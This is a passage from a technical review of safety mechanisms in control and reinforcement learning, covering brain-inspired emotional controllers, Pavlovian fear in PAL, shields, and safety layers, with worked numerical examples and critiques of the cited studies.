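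*Bio-inspired Microgrid Management based on Brain's Sensorimotor Gating* (2025) describes emotional learning controllers as widely used and illustrates them with frequency control in a microgrid, a small local power network. When demand exceeds supply, the frequency falls, and too strong a correction pushes it past its target. The controller's amygdala part supplies a fast correction, while its orbitofrontal part compares expected with actual outcomes and reduces that correction when it is too strong.

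### What the stability results cover

A controller that learns while it runs can make a plant unstable. Shahmirzadi studied this risk numerically for a simple linear plant. He divided a region of possible starting states into small cells, followed the system from each one, and counted a start as stable if the system stayed inside the region. With only the amygdala part active, raising its learning rate from 0.1 to 1 shrank the stable region, mainly where the plant's output was negative. From one starting state, the system settled at low learning rates, oscillated at 0.4 and 0.5, and became unstable at higher rates. When he added the orbitofrontal part, the amygdala's learning rate mattered much less. These results hold only for the plant and gains he tested.

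Rubio Scola, Rodolfo Garcia Carrillo and Hespanha (2023), in *Limbic system-inspired performance-guaranteed control for nonlinear multi-agent systems with uncertainties*, offer a general proof. They object that earlier controllers with guarantees changed the brain model to make the mathematics work, for example by omitting the thalamus node. Their own version keeps that node and adds a term that responds to accumulated error. It covers plants of the form

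$$x^{(n)} = f(x) + g(x)\,u + d(x,t),$$

in which the control action u affects the nth derivative of the plant's position, f and g are unknown, and d is a disturbance. The analysis guarantees stability and limits the effect of disturbances on performance. It assumes that the state and the disturbance stay within known bounds, that g is always positive (so the control action always pushes in the expected direction), that f and 1/g are continuous, and that the target trajectory is smooth and bounded. Rubio Scola and colleagues tested the controller on a simulated team of flexible robot arms.

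The assumption that the state stays within bounds is the most demanding one for safety, because it assumes much of what a safety guarantee would have to prove. A stable controller can also cause a catastrophe on the way to its target. A submarine that overshoots a target depth of 100 metres by 5.15% reaches about 105 metres before it settles, so it would run aground if the seabed were at 103 metres.

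### When an emotional signal represents danger

Tracking error measures poor performance, which may be unrelated to danger. A car half a metre from the centre of its lane has the same tracking error on an empty road as beside an oncoming lorry. If its planned path leads into a wall, following the path perfectly keeps the error at zero until the crash. Shahmirzadi doesn't claim that his controller feels fear. He deliberately doesn't distinguish signals for hope from signals for fear, and allows that emotional control may be "merely an analog version of reinforcement learning with critic". The same brain model appears in *Design an Ontology for Cognitive Business Strategy Based on Customer Satisfaction* (2025), whose task involves no physical danger.

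The architecture becomes a danger module if the emotional signal measures harm, or closeness to harm, and the output triggers a protective response such as braking. The emotional signal would have to be positive for danger, because the amygdala part learns nothing from a negative one. The designer would also have to keep the sensory input from going negative, or the amygdala weights would no longer be permanent. In a microgrid, the emotional signal could stay at zero during ordinary changes in frequency and rise only as the network approached a blackout.

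None of these applications uses the model in this way. The truck experiment comes closest, because its purpose was to prevent a rollover, but its emotional signal doesn't include the roll angle. The margin against rolling over comes from the desired speed, which the designer supplies from outside the emotional model. A signal that rose from 0 to 1 as the truck approached its tipping point would have represented danger, and the controller could have learned from it without tipping over, though someone would first have had to work out where the tipping point was.

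## Pavlovian fear that biases choice

Pavlovian avoidance learning (PAL) adds a fear system to an ordinary Q-learner. The fear only biases the choice between actions, whereas an emotional learning controller turns what it has learned directly into a control action. Mahajan and colleagues built PAL to study what they call the safety-efficiency dilemma, in which a learner that avoids pain from the start gets hurt less but takes longer to find rewards.

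### Earlier models

PAL's equations follow a 2006 model by Dayan, Niv, Seymour and Daw, which described how a Pavlovian attraction to reward interacts with instrumental choice. One of their tasks was negative automaintenance, in which a pigeon keeps pecking at a lit key that signals food, although each peck cancels the food. The pigeon would get more food by not pecking, but pecking is its built-in response to anything that predicts food. PAL replaces the attraction with fear and replaces the peck with withdrawal.

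In older theories of avoidance, such as Mowrer's two-factor theory from around 1950, fear mainly helps the instrumental system learn which actions are good. In the 2006 model and in PAL, the Pavlovian system directly influences the choice.

PAL also builds on MaxPain, Elfwing and Seymour's 2017 algorithm. MaxPain learns about reward and punishment with two separate Q-functions, which makes exploration more conservative, as Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*. A later extension by Wang, Elfwing and Uchibe discounts the two signals at different rates and adapts the weight of each system. Because a Q-function scores actions, MaxPain can learn that stepping forward at a ledge hurts. PAL's fear system scores only places, so it can learn that the ledge is bad, but something else has to determine which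 action counts as withdrawal.

### How PAL chooses an action

PAL first extracts the punishment from the reward R:

$$p = -\min(R, 0).$$

A reward of −0.1 gives a punishment of 0.1, and any positive reward gives 0. The fear system then learns a value for each state:

$$V_p(s) \leftarrow V_p(s) + \alpha\,\big[p + \gamma V_p(s') - V_p(s)\big].$$

V_p predicts the total pain still to come and is never negative. It excludes rewards, so a prize at the end of a painful path can't offset the pain along the way. The Q-learner learns from the full reward, so a punishment counts in both systems.

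The two systems meet in the propensity of each action:

$$\rho(s,a) = \begin{cases} (1-\omega)\,Q(s,a) + \omega V_p(s) & \text{if } a \text{ is a withdrawal action},\\ (1-\omega)\,Q(s,a) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The gating weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and at 0 the agent is an ordinary Q-learner. Fear has to favour some actions over others, because adding the same number to every propensity would not change the choice.

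The agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(ρ/τ). The temperature τ sets how random the choice is. In the simulations, τ starts at 1 and falls to about 0.04 after 1,000 episodes.

As a side effect, the factor 1 − ω makes a fearful agent less decisive. Suppose neither of two actions is a withdrawal, and their Q-values differ by 0.1. Without fear, the agent chooses the better one about 13 times as often as the other. At ω = 0.9, the difference shrinks to 0.01, and the agent chooses the better one only 1.3 times as often.

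Mahajan and colleagues contrast PAL with agents that maximise the average of their worst outcomes. They argue that such an agent solves the wrong problem, even though it solves it correctly, whereas Pavlovian fear addresses the right problem but gives the wrong solution. They don't claim that a separate fear system is necessary, and they accept that greater sensitivity to punishment might produce similar behaviour.

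### A ledge where falls hurt

Suppose a fall from the ledge now hurts and gives a reward of −20. One short trip in ten ends in a fall, so the short route is worth 5.1 − 2 = 3.1, while the long route is still worth 2. The agent chooses between them at the start, where taking the long route counts as withdrawal. Taken literally, PAL would also treat the penalty for each move as pain, but this example counts only falls as pain.

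If the agent always takes the short route, V_p at the start is 0.1 × 20 = 2. The short route then has a propensity of 3.1(1 − ω), and the long route has 2(1 − ω) + 2ω = 2. Withdrawal has the higher propensity when ω exceeds 1 − 2/3.1, or about 0.355. At that weight, fear affects the choice as much as raising the penalty for a fall from 20 to 31, the threshold for a fixed penalty.

But withdrawal also reduces the fear that causes it. If the agent takes the short route on a fraction x of its trips, V_p is only 2x. At ω = 0.5, the short route's propensity is 1.55 and the long route's is 1 + x, so the two are equal at x = 0.55. An agent that nearly always takes the action with the higher propensity therefore ends up taking the short route on about 55% of its trips.

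| Fixed fear weight ω | Trips by the short route | Falls per 100 trips | Average return, including pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.1 | 100% | 10 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.7 | 24% | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 6% | 0.6 | 2.1 |

More fear means fewer falls and less reward, but below ω = 1 the falls never stop. For example, if ω is 0.5 and the agent updates its fear, V_p, once per trip with a learning rate of 0.1, a first fall raises V_p from 0 to 2. The agent prefers the long route while V_p is above 1.1, and each painless trip reduces V_p by a tenth. After six trips on the long route V_p is 1.06, so the agent returns to the ledge and keeps crossing until it falls again, which takes ten crossings on average. If some fear remains from the previous fall when the agent falls again, it may stay away for up to ten trips.

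The fear memory is "un-erasable", as Mahajan and colleagues call it, only in the sense that rewards can't cancel it; painless experience can. This makes the fear realistic as well as temporary. If only one crossing in a hundred ended in a fall, V_p would be at most 0.2, while the intrinsic fear score would hardly change. With that V_p, the agent would choose the long route only if ω exceeded 0.95.

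### How fear is turned down

A constant ω makes the agent pay for its caution even after it knows the environment well. PAL can instead adjust ω according to how surprising recent events have been. It keeps a running average, Ω, of the size of the Q-learner's prediction errors:

$$\Omega \leftarrow (1 - \alpha_\Omega \alpha)\,\Omega + \alpha_\Omega \alpha\,|\delta|, \qquad \omega = \min(\kappa\Omega,\, 1).$$

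Here δ is the prediction error, α the learning rate, α_Ω a number between 0 and 1 that slows the averaging, and κ a scaling factor. Psychologists call this average Pearce-Hall associability, and earlier studies of fear learning found that it correlates with skin conductance and activity in the amygdala. The agent is meant to be cautious in a new environment, because its errors are large, and to become less cautious as its predictions improve.

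In the main simulation, Mahajan and colleagues set α to 0.1, α_Ω to 0.6 and κ to 6.5. Each new error therefore has a weight of 0.06, and an old error's influence halves about every 11 steps.

With these settings, the rule doesn't match the idea behind it, because the agent is least protected on its first steps, when it knows the least. The researchers start the fear weight Ω at zero in the simulations because they have no principled way to set it, and V_p starts at zero too.

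The rule also raises ω after good surprises as well as bad ones. When the agent first enters a painful state, the reward of −0.1 produces an error of 0.1 and raises ω by about 0.04. When it first reaches the goal, the reward of 1 produces an error of about 1 and raises ω by 0.39, about ten times as much. V_p doesn't rise, so the extra weight on fear matters only where the agent already expects pain.

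A further problem is that danger and uncertainty are different things. Once the agent at the painful ledge knows the correct values, a safe crossing and a fall still differ by 29 points. With a probability p of falling, the average error at the ledge is 58p(1 − p):

| Probability of a fall | Average size of the error |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 14.5 |
| 0.9 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 0 |

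A ledge that is nearly always fatal produces no more uncertainty than one that is usually safe, and a certain fall produces none. This is harmless if the Q-learner already rejects the route, as it would here at a risk of 0.9, but it matters when a predictable injury leads to a large reward. A robot that always suffers damage of 20 on the way to a prize of 50 makes no prediction errors, so ω falls to zero and fear doesn't hold it back, even if the damage adds up until the robot breaks.

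Uncertainty also falls while an agent stays away from danger. Suppose ω is 0.9 when the agent at the ledge switches to the long route, where nothing surprises it any more. After the eight moves of one trip, ω is 0.55. After a second trip it is 0.33, which is too low to keep the agent away, so it goes back to the ledge. With ω fixed at 0.5, it would have stayed away for at least six trips.

Other researchers have proposed reducing the influence of fear according to how much control the agent has, instead of how predictable the outcome is. In a 2019 model by Dorfman and Gershman, the agent relies on whichever system, Pavlovian or instrumental, has been the more useful predictor. A 2022 study by Ligneul and colleagues suggests that controllability may determine which system is used. If a shock always comes, whatever the agent does, PAL still reduces the influence of fear because the shock is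 perfectly predictable. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that associability can't separate different kinds of uncertainty, but argue that it is more stable than Dorfman and Gershman's measure and works in larger tasks.

### Grid worlds

The main simulation used a grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and a punishment of 0.1 in each painful square. One move in ten slipped sideways. Mahajan and colleagues compared a plain Q-learner with four PAL agents, three with ω fixed at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and one with a flexible ω. Each agent learned for 1,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results over ten runs. They measured safety by total pain during learning and efficiency by total steps.

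Raising the fixed weight to 0.5 reduced pain but increased the number of steps. At 0.9, the agent did badly on both measures, because episodes ended only at the goal and such a fearful agent rarely reached it. Its indecision may have contributed. The flexible agent was almost as safe as the agent at 0.5 and needed far fewer steps. Its weight was high at first and settled at 0.42, because the random slips kept producing prediction errors.

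A final weight of 0.42 isn't much lower than 0.5. The researchers tested no fixed weight between 0.1 and 0.5 in this grid, so part of the flexible agent's advantage may have come from settling at a better weight rather than changing it over time. Another simulation gives stronger evidence for flexibility. The goal moved to a different corner after 500 episodes, and the flexible agent found it efficiently, while the agent with a fixed weight of 0.5 kept to its old behaviour.

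In the T-maze, the left arm contained a reward of 0.1 and the right arm a reward of 1, but even the safest path to the right arm brought 0.5 of pain. After discounting, the right arm was only slightly better, and the plain Q-learner visited both arms about equally often. Agents with a higher constant level of fear visited the right arm less and learned less about the value of the states leading to it.

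Mahajan and colleagues see this as a strength because an agent that turns down large rewards after an immediate loss has a soft upper limit on its losses. But they demonstrated the limit with a constant weight and the gain in efficiency with a flexible one, and the limit weakens as fear fades.

Constant fear can also cause the pain it is meant to prevent. In a grid with three routes of varying painfulness, raising ω to 0.7 made learning safer. Above that, agents searched so long for a painless route to the goal that they could take more steps and suffer more pain. The researchers also built a model of chronic pain, in which an agent kept suffering for as long as it stayed still. An agent with constant fear often failed to reach the goal and remained in pain, while one with flexible fear overcame its reluctance to move.

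To find PAL's withdrawal actions, the researchers first trained an agent in the same grid, from random starting points, with punishments but no rewards. The reported pain comes from the 1,000 episodes of learning that followed, and the plain Q-learner had no such pretraining. PAL's lower pain therefore reflects earlier experience of where the painful squares were, as well as fear. The researchers treat this pretraining as a stand-in for evolution, and note that suitable starting values could replace it.

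They also chose κ and α_Ω separately for each environment by trying many combinations, since the size of prediction errors depends on the rewards. The score that guided the search was

$$\frac{1}{\text{pain}^2 + \text{steps}^2},$$

with each quantity divided by the worst total in that run. The results held for settings close to the chosen ones. Mahajan and colleagues nevertheless make only the modest claim that some pair of settings improves the trade-off in each environment. Finding that pair took many complete rounds of learning, each with its own pain, which a robot that can break only once doesn't have.

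One of the other environments included death. A predator moved along a regular path, and a collision subtracted 1 point and ended the episode. Flexible fear improved the trade-off there too, but the agent still received a signal from the collision and returned to learn from it in the next episode.

### Testing the idea on people

To test whether people adjust their fear in this way, Mahajan and colleagues had 28 healthy volunteers play a virtual-reality game with electric shocks. On each of 240 trials, a jellyfish appeared and took on one of four colours. The player had to touch it or pull back, and then either received a shock or did not. Touching avoided the shock 80% of the time for one colour, and pulling back did so equally often for another. For the remaining two colours, players received a shock half the time in the first 120 trials, whatever they did. After that, these colours became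 controllable in the same way as the first two.

Players received 89 shocks on average. Random choice would have led to 120, and a player who knew all the rules would still have received about 66. The researchers predicted that fear would cause mistaken withdrawals and make players slower to touch and faster to pull back, and that these effects would shrink as the game became more predictable.

The direct measurements did not confirm this. The bias towards withdrawal in the first half narrowly missed significance in choices (p = 0.0504) and was also not significant in reaction times (p = 0.088). The predicted decline in the bias was further from significance, with p = 0.76 for choices and 0.15 for reaction times. Mahajan and colleagues attribute these results to noisy measures, which can't distinguish a fearful withdrawal from a random guess. The measures also don't account for most players'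 general tendency to touch the jellyfish.

The researchers therefore fitted four learning models to the data, each extending the previous one. A second set of models also predicted reaction times by assuming that evidence builds up until it triggers a response. The researchers scored each model on how well it should predict data left out of the fitting, with lower scores being better.

| Model | Score for choices | Score for choices and reaction times |
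|---|---|---|
| Instrumental learning only | 8,201.5 | 12,539.1 |
| With a general tendency to touch or pull back | 7,960.0 | 12,303.0 |
| With fixed Pavlovian fear | 7,947.8 | 12,296.4 |
| With flexible Pavlovian fear | 7,863.8 | 12,205.5 |

The general tendency improved the scores the most, and fixed fear added little. Making fear flexible improved the scores by another 84 and 91 points, so some part of the players' behaviour changed during the game.

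That change may have been in how consistently players chose, rather than in fear. In the flexible model, the fitted ω declined over the trials, which weakened fear but also increased the factor 1 − ω on the instrumental values. The model can therefore fit players who become more consistent as they learn, whereas the three simpler models keep the randomness of choice constant. A model without fear whose randomness declined over time would have separated the two explanations, but the four models did not include one.

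Uncertainty also only decreased in this game, so its effects are hard to separate from the effects of practice or getting used to the shocks. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter test would also include colours that became less predictable. They had hoped to measure skin conductance and brain activity, but the players' movements spoiled the recordings, so the study had no independent measure of fear.

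The editors of eLife called the main conclusion of the study by Mahajan and colleagues "convincing". That conclusion is about what a flexible combination of the two systems can achieve, and the simulations support it better than the human data support the claim that people use such a combination. Mahajan is more cautious in the doctoral thesis *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines* (2025), which presents uncertainty gating as a hypothesis and the jellyfish game as a basic test of it. Because Pavlovian withdrawal can be the wrong choice, the thesis also proposes a way for the brain's dopamine system to combine several values optimally.

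### Navigating by radio cues

Engineers have since used the Pavlovian idea for teams of autonomous agents such as drones. In *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents*, Guidi, Shan and colleagues (2026) simulated four agents searching for a hidden radio beacon on a grid of 24 by 36 metres. Openings in the walls, called gates, served as attractive cues because they led to a clear line of sight to the beacon. Areas without GPS served as aversive cues because agents could not locate themselves accurately there. An agent gained 5 points for entering a gate and lost 5 for entering an area without GPS.

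Across 60 runs of 2,400 episodes, agents with Pavlovian and instrumental learning found a competent policy much earlier than agents with instrumental learning alone. Agents that could also plan ahead with a learned model of the environment did best.

In their follow-up, Shan and colleagues raised the cue rewards to 8 points in each direction and ran 40 simulations of 1,200 episodes. The score for each action was

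$$Q(s,a) + \beta\, g(s,a),$$

where g is positive for a move through a gate towards the beacon, negative for a move into an area without GPS, and zero otherwise. The full system, with planning, needed about 200 episodes to reach stable performance, fewer than any other version. In one example, agents without planning completed the task in 31 steps by the end of training.

This fear is less strictly Pavlovian than PAL's. The cue rewards enter the Q-learning update as well as the bias, so they change the reward the agents learn from. The weight β also stays at 1, so the agents never reduce the influence of fear. They do adjust the balance between planning and habit according to how reliable each has been.

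The strength of the aversion is also a doubtful measure of danger. In the published formula, it equals the absolute value of the agent's current state, and that value includes the 100 points for completing the mission. An agent close to success would therefore avoid an area without GPS much more strongly than an agent far from success, even if both areas were equally bad.

Shan and colleagues describe their system as safer, but they compare the methods by the number of steps to the goal and by example paths, not by collisions. The penalty is 8 points for losing GPS and only 1.2 for hitting a wall, so the agents have much more reason to avoid poor reception than a crash. The researchers also assume that the agents have already learned what the cues mean. Guidi and colleagues suggest that agents could learn this by recording how well they do after meeting each cue. That would do little harm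 when a cue predicts poor reception, but learning that a cue predicts a crash would require at least one agent to crash.

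## Reflex layers beneath a learned policy

A reflex layer is a fixed rule that replaces the policy's action whenever a trigger condition holds, whatever reward the agent expects. A Pavlovian bias only makes withdrawal more attractive, so the agent can still choose another action if its value is high enough. *Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling* proposes an intermediate approach, in which a trained regulator smoothly scales the agent's actions according to the constraint violations it predicts.

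### Which layer overrules which

The idea of building a robot on top of simple protective behaviour goes back to *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986). The lowest layer, level 0, avoids contact with objects. Level 1 makes the robot wander, and level 2 makes it head for distant places that look reachable. Engineers build and debug level 0 first and never alter it afterwards.

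Higher layers can overrule level 0, but level 0 cannot overrule them. A higher layer can read a lower layer's data and suppress that layer's normal signals by substituting its own. The lower layer keeps running, with no information about the interference. If a higher layer produces nothing in time, the robot falls back on the behaviour below, but this does not protect it when a higher layer sends a bad command.

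Brooks's Avoid module doesn't override anything either. It treats each point the sonar detects as a force that pushes the robot away and weakens with the square of the distance. It then adds the desired heading as another force and steers by the sum. The result is a compromise between goals, so Avoid is closer to a bias than to a reflex.

A protective reflex must be able to override the policy. The policy proposes an action, the reflex layer checks it, and only the checked action reaches the motors. Recovery RL works this way with a learned critic as the trigger, and so did the human who blocked the Pong agent. Of the two methods below, the first calculates the trigger from a formal specification and the second from a simple model of the next step.

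### Shielding

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a filter, called a shield, before learning begins. The designer supplies a safety specification and a coarse model of what the environment can do, called an abstraction. The specification is written in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about sequences of events.

Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out per second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while a valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent's task is to save energy. The shield takes four steps to build and use:

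1. The algorithm translates the specification into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that detects any violation.
2. It combines the automaton with the abstraction to form a game. On each turn, the environment does anything the abstraction allows, and the agent then chooses an action.
3. It finds the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can avoid a violation for ever, whatever the environment does.
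4. While the agent runs, the shield allows only actions that are certain to stay in the winning region.

For the tank, the shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. Three seconds of maximum inflow would raise the level from 93 to 99 litres, and from 94 to 100. A filter that checked only the next second might let the valve open at 95 litres. A second later, the tank could hold 97 litres. Closing the valve then would break the three-second rule, and leaving it open for two more seconds could raise the level to 101.

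A post-posed shield checks the agent's chosen action and replaces it only if it is unsafe, so it is a reflex layer in the strict sense. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates preemptive shielding for grid worlds. Its toolkit generates a formal model from the environment and hides unsafe actions from the agent at every training step.

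Alshiekh and colleagues tested a deep Q-network that learned to drive a simulated car around a block. It learned faster with a shield and never crashed, whereas the unshielded version was still crashing at the end of training. In the tank task, shielded and unshielded agents both found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. Computing the shield took at most two seconds for the car and less than one for the tank. These are small problems, and the tank's game has only 602 states. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) review the field in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* and weigh shielding's formal guarantees against its poorer scalability.

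### Correcting an action with a formula

A list of safe actions is impractical when an action is a continuous quantity such as a speed or a force. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, instead change the proposed action as little as possible. Each constraint i has a safety signal c_i, such as a temperature or a position, that must stay at or below a limit C_i. A small neural network learns how sensitive the signal is to each part of the action, which gives a linear prediction of its next value:

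$$c_i(s') \approx c_i(s) + g_i(s)^\top a.$$

If at most one constraint needs correcting at a time, the nearest safe action has a closed formula:

$$\mu_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{g_i^\top a + c_i(s) - C_i}{g_i^\top g_i}\right), \qquad a^* = a - \mu_j\, g_j,$$

where *a* is the proposed action, a* the corrected one and j the constraint with the largest μ. Like the multiplier of a constrained learner, μ is a Lagrange multiplier, but the layer calculates it afresh for every action instead of adjusting it over many episodes.

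Suppose a robot is at x = 0.85, and x must not exceed 0.9. Each unit of the action's first component moves it by 0.1 towards the wall, and the second component moves it along the wall, so g = (0.1, 0). The policy outputs (1, 0.5), which would take the robot to x = 0.95. The formula gives μ = (0.1 + 0.85 − 0.9)/0.01 = 5, and the corrected action is (1, 0.5) − 5 × (0.1, 0) = (0.5, 0.5). This takes the robot to the limit of 0.9 and doesn't change its movement along the wall.

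Dalal and colleagues tested the safety layer in four simulated tasks, two with a ball and two with a spaceship that had to avoid walls. With the layer, the agent never broke a constraint in ten runs of each task. They also tried penalising the agent near the walls, but this led to many violations at all six widths they tested for the penalised zone. In the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the safety layer learned to reach the target. The researchers used only one penalty size for each type of task, 1 for the ball and 1,000 for the spaceship, which weakens the comparison with penalties.

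The count of zero also excludes violations from the episodes used to train the linear model. The researchers first ran 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, ending an episode early if the agent broke a constraint. Dalal and colleagues argue that in a real plant, a cautious backup controller takes over at the limit, and the operator can set that limit well short of real danger. The method then learns from crossing the limit rather than from accidents, but only where such a backup already exists.

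### Fear when the model is wrong

A shield's protection depends on how accurately it models the environment. In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, any environment behaviour that the abstraction rules out counts as a win for the agent. The shield then allows every action, whereas an animal would become more careful after such a surprise. Their safety proof is still sound because it doesn't cover this case.

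*Fear Field* (Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues, 2023) makes the shield stricter after a wrong prediction. The shield uses a learned model to predict where each action leads. When the agent ends up somewhere else, the distance between the predicted and actual positions becomes the width of a "fear field" around every known unsafe state. The shield then blocks actions predicted to end inside the field. The field disappears once the retrained model has predicted correctly for a set number of steps (800 in the experiments).

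The test used a 10-by-10 grid with 16 holes in the ice. The robot moved one square at a time for the first 350 episodes, then the ice became slippery and each move carried it an extra square. If the robot is two squares from a hole, the old model predicts that it can safely move to the square in between, but it would slide into the hole. After one earlier slip, the field has a width of 1, so that square is off limits and the shield blocks the move. If the first slip happens there, the field can't prevent the fall.

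| Method | Rate of unsafe states |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.772% |
| Q-learning with a shield | 0.0156% |
| Q-learning with a shield and fear field | 0.00179% |

The ordinary shield cut the rate about fiftyfold, and the fear field cut the remainder about ninefold. The agent with the fear field never entered an unsafe state in 30 of the 50 trials, but it took longer to settle on a new path after the change because the field blocked its old one. In two trials, it never settled on a path after the ice returned to normal. The model had not updated properly, and the agent kept moving into an unsafe state without gathering data that could correct the model.

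Like the flexible weight in PAL, the fear field grows with prediction error. Here the error is in predicted position rather than reward, so an unexpected reward doesn't make the agent more fearful. The designer still has to mark every hole in advance, and the environment in this test was deterministic. *Towards robust shielded reinforcement learning through adaptive constraints and exploration* (Odriozola Olalde, Zamalloa and colleagues, 2025) develops the framework further.

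### What an overridden agent learns

When a reflex replaces the action a policy proposed, the agent's designer must decide how to record the outcome in the learning data. The designer can attribute it to the executed action or to the proposed one, and can also penalize the proposed action. These choices have very different effects at the ledge.

Suppose the agent has already learned the correct values for the short route, and someone then adds a reflex that turns it back at the ledge. Turning back has a penalty of 1, like any other move. The table shows the agent's final values at the ledge.

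| Record of the blocked step | Stepping forward | Turning back | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed action only | 7.1 | 5.1 | Keeps returning to the ledge |
| Both actions, no penalty | 0 | 0 | Takes the long route, but has no preference at the ledge |
| Both actions, penalty of 5 for the proposal | −5 | 0 | Takes the long route, and turns back at the ledge |

If only the executed action enters the data, the agent never learns that stepping forward no longer works. That step's old value of 7.1 makes the approach look worth 6.1, so the agent keeps moving between the approach and the ledge, losing a point each time. If the blocked step is also recorded as leading back to the approach, as in Recovery RL, its value falls to 0. The agent then learns that the short route is a dead end, but not that the step is dangerous. Turning back becomes better than trying to cross only with the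 penalty.

Alshiekh and colleagues consider training the agent with and without a penalty for proposing unsafe actions. Without the penalty, an optimal policy can include unsafe proposals, because the shield always replaces them with safe actions. With it, the agent can learn to avoid unsafe proposals without ever carrying one out, but nothing guarantees that it will avoid all of them. They conclude that the shield has to stay in place after training in either case. A preemptive shield instead hides unsafe actions from the agent, which therefore never tries them, so its value estimates for them may be meaningless.

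Penalizing an agent for unsafe proposals can also harm the policy it learns under a shield. In a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent, Alshiekh and colleagues let some agents rank three actions, and the shield executed the highest-ranked safe one. Only the agent that ranked actions and received no penalty found the best path. The penalty punishes the agent for a proposal that does no harm, because the shield corrects it. Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues nevertheless subtract 10 points for an action that the shield blocks and 2 for one that only the fear field blocks, though they note that researchers disagree about whether such penalties help.

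### Taking the layer away

In a Pong experiment, Saunders and colleagues tested what happened when a human stopped blocking the agent's dangerous actions. The agent occasionally took those actions again, despite a very large penalty. Months of safe behaviour under a reflex would therefore be poor evidence that the policy itself is safe.

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result, using a filter during training and then removing it. The filter relies on a control barrier function, which measures how far the system is from the edge of the safe region. It limits how fast the system can approach that edge, and the limit falls to zero at the edge. The filter corrects unsafe actions with a closed-form formula, and an extra reward term favours safe ones. A Unitree G1 humanoid trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs in the real world without a filter.

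The two results are compatible, because the relapses in Pong came mostly from continued learning. If the humanoid's policy was fixed after training, it could not forget what it had learned. A policy may therefore stay safe after its reflex is removed if it was trained with a safety signal and stops learning afterwards. The humanoid shows that removing the reflex can work on a physical robot, but a demonstration can't establish how often a robot without the reflex would fail in situations it did not practise.

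### Where reflexes fail

A reflex can trigger when there is no danger. If someone put up a railing that made the ledge safe, the short route would be worth 6 and the long route 2. If the reflex still turned the agent back, the agent would lose 4 points on every trip and could never discover the railing. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible, in the sense that it blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction could then cause a violation. But how often it blocks safe actions depends on how closely the abstraction matches the real environment. If the tank's inflow never exceeded 1 litre per second, opening the valve at 96 litres would be safe, yet the shield would still block that action above 93 litres. In *A Dynamic Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Navigation Tasks*, Dawood, Shokry and Bennewitz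 (2024) warn that hard constraints can hinder exploration and lower reward, and they let the shield change during learning.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) revises the shield as the agent learns how likely each outcome is. These updates temporarily lowered performance in three of the paper's test environments. An agent whose shield used the true probabilities could generally explore more freely. The paper also argues against trying to estimate every probability perfectly, since that would mean taking risks in places the policy rarely visits. This limits how far an adaptive reflex can correct its false alarms, because some agent has to cross a ledge to find out that it is safe.

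Two reflexes can also require different corrections. The formula of Dalal and colleagues corrects only the constraint with the largest μ, which can fail in a corner. Suppose the robot is at (0.85, 0.88), both coordinates have a limit of 0.9, and the policy proposes the action (1, 1). The values of μ are 5 and 8, so the layer corrects only the second component of the action, and the robot moves to (0.95, 0.9). If the policy proposes (1, 1) again, the layer corrects only the first component, and the second coordinate reaches the wall at 1.0.

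Dalal and colleagues report no trouble near corners, perhaps because the ball's target never appeared within 0.2 of a wall and the policy had little reason to go near one. For systems with overlapping constraints, they suggest treating the smallest distance to any wall as a single constraint, or solving the full optimisation problem. Shielding handles conflicts earlier, because the algorithm considers all the rules together. For example, the tank's 93-litre limit follows from combining the rules on overflow and valve wear. If the rules are incompatible, no starting state is in the winning region, and the designer finds out before the agent runs.

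Such a calculation cannot reveal a danger that the designer left out. The shield for the submarine game Seaquest made sure the player surfaced before running out of oxygen, but it had no rule against hitting enemies. Alshiekh and colleagues consider some model of what is unsafe unavoidable. Other researchers learn part of that model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) trains a shield on safe and unsafe final states, without expert rules, so some episodes have to end unsafely first. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) infers hidden properties of the environment while the agent runs, which helps when a known danger behaves in a new way but not when the danger is unknown.

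The hardest case is a state from which every action is unsafe. The best response is to keep the agent from reaching it, which is the purpose of the winning region. Engineers also call this region the recoverable set, and it corresponds to the viability kernel of Massiani and colleagues. Dalal and colleagues leave a margin instead of computing this set. In their spaceship tasks, the margin was 0.05 units in a corridor 1 unit wide. If the ship could slow down by 0.1 units per second every second, it could stop within that margin only from speeds below √(2 × 0.1 × 0.05) = 0.1 units per second. A ship that entered the margin faster than that would hit the wall whatever the layer did. A reflex based on the recoverable set would limit the ship's speed according to its distance from the wall, so it would act earlier on a fast ship than on a slow one.

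*Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* goes further by verifying before use that the shield can find a safe action in every state. This may be impossible in a random environment, because almost every action carries some risk. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) therefore avoids absolute thresholds and adjusts how strict the shield is. When no action is safe enough, the shield falls back on the safest available action. An agent already sliding towards the edge may still fall, but this gives it the best chance of stopping.

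## Innate aversions and the optimal reward problem

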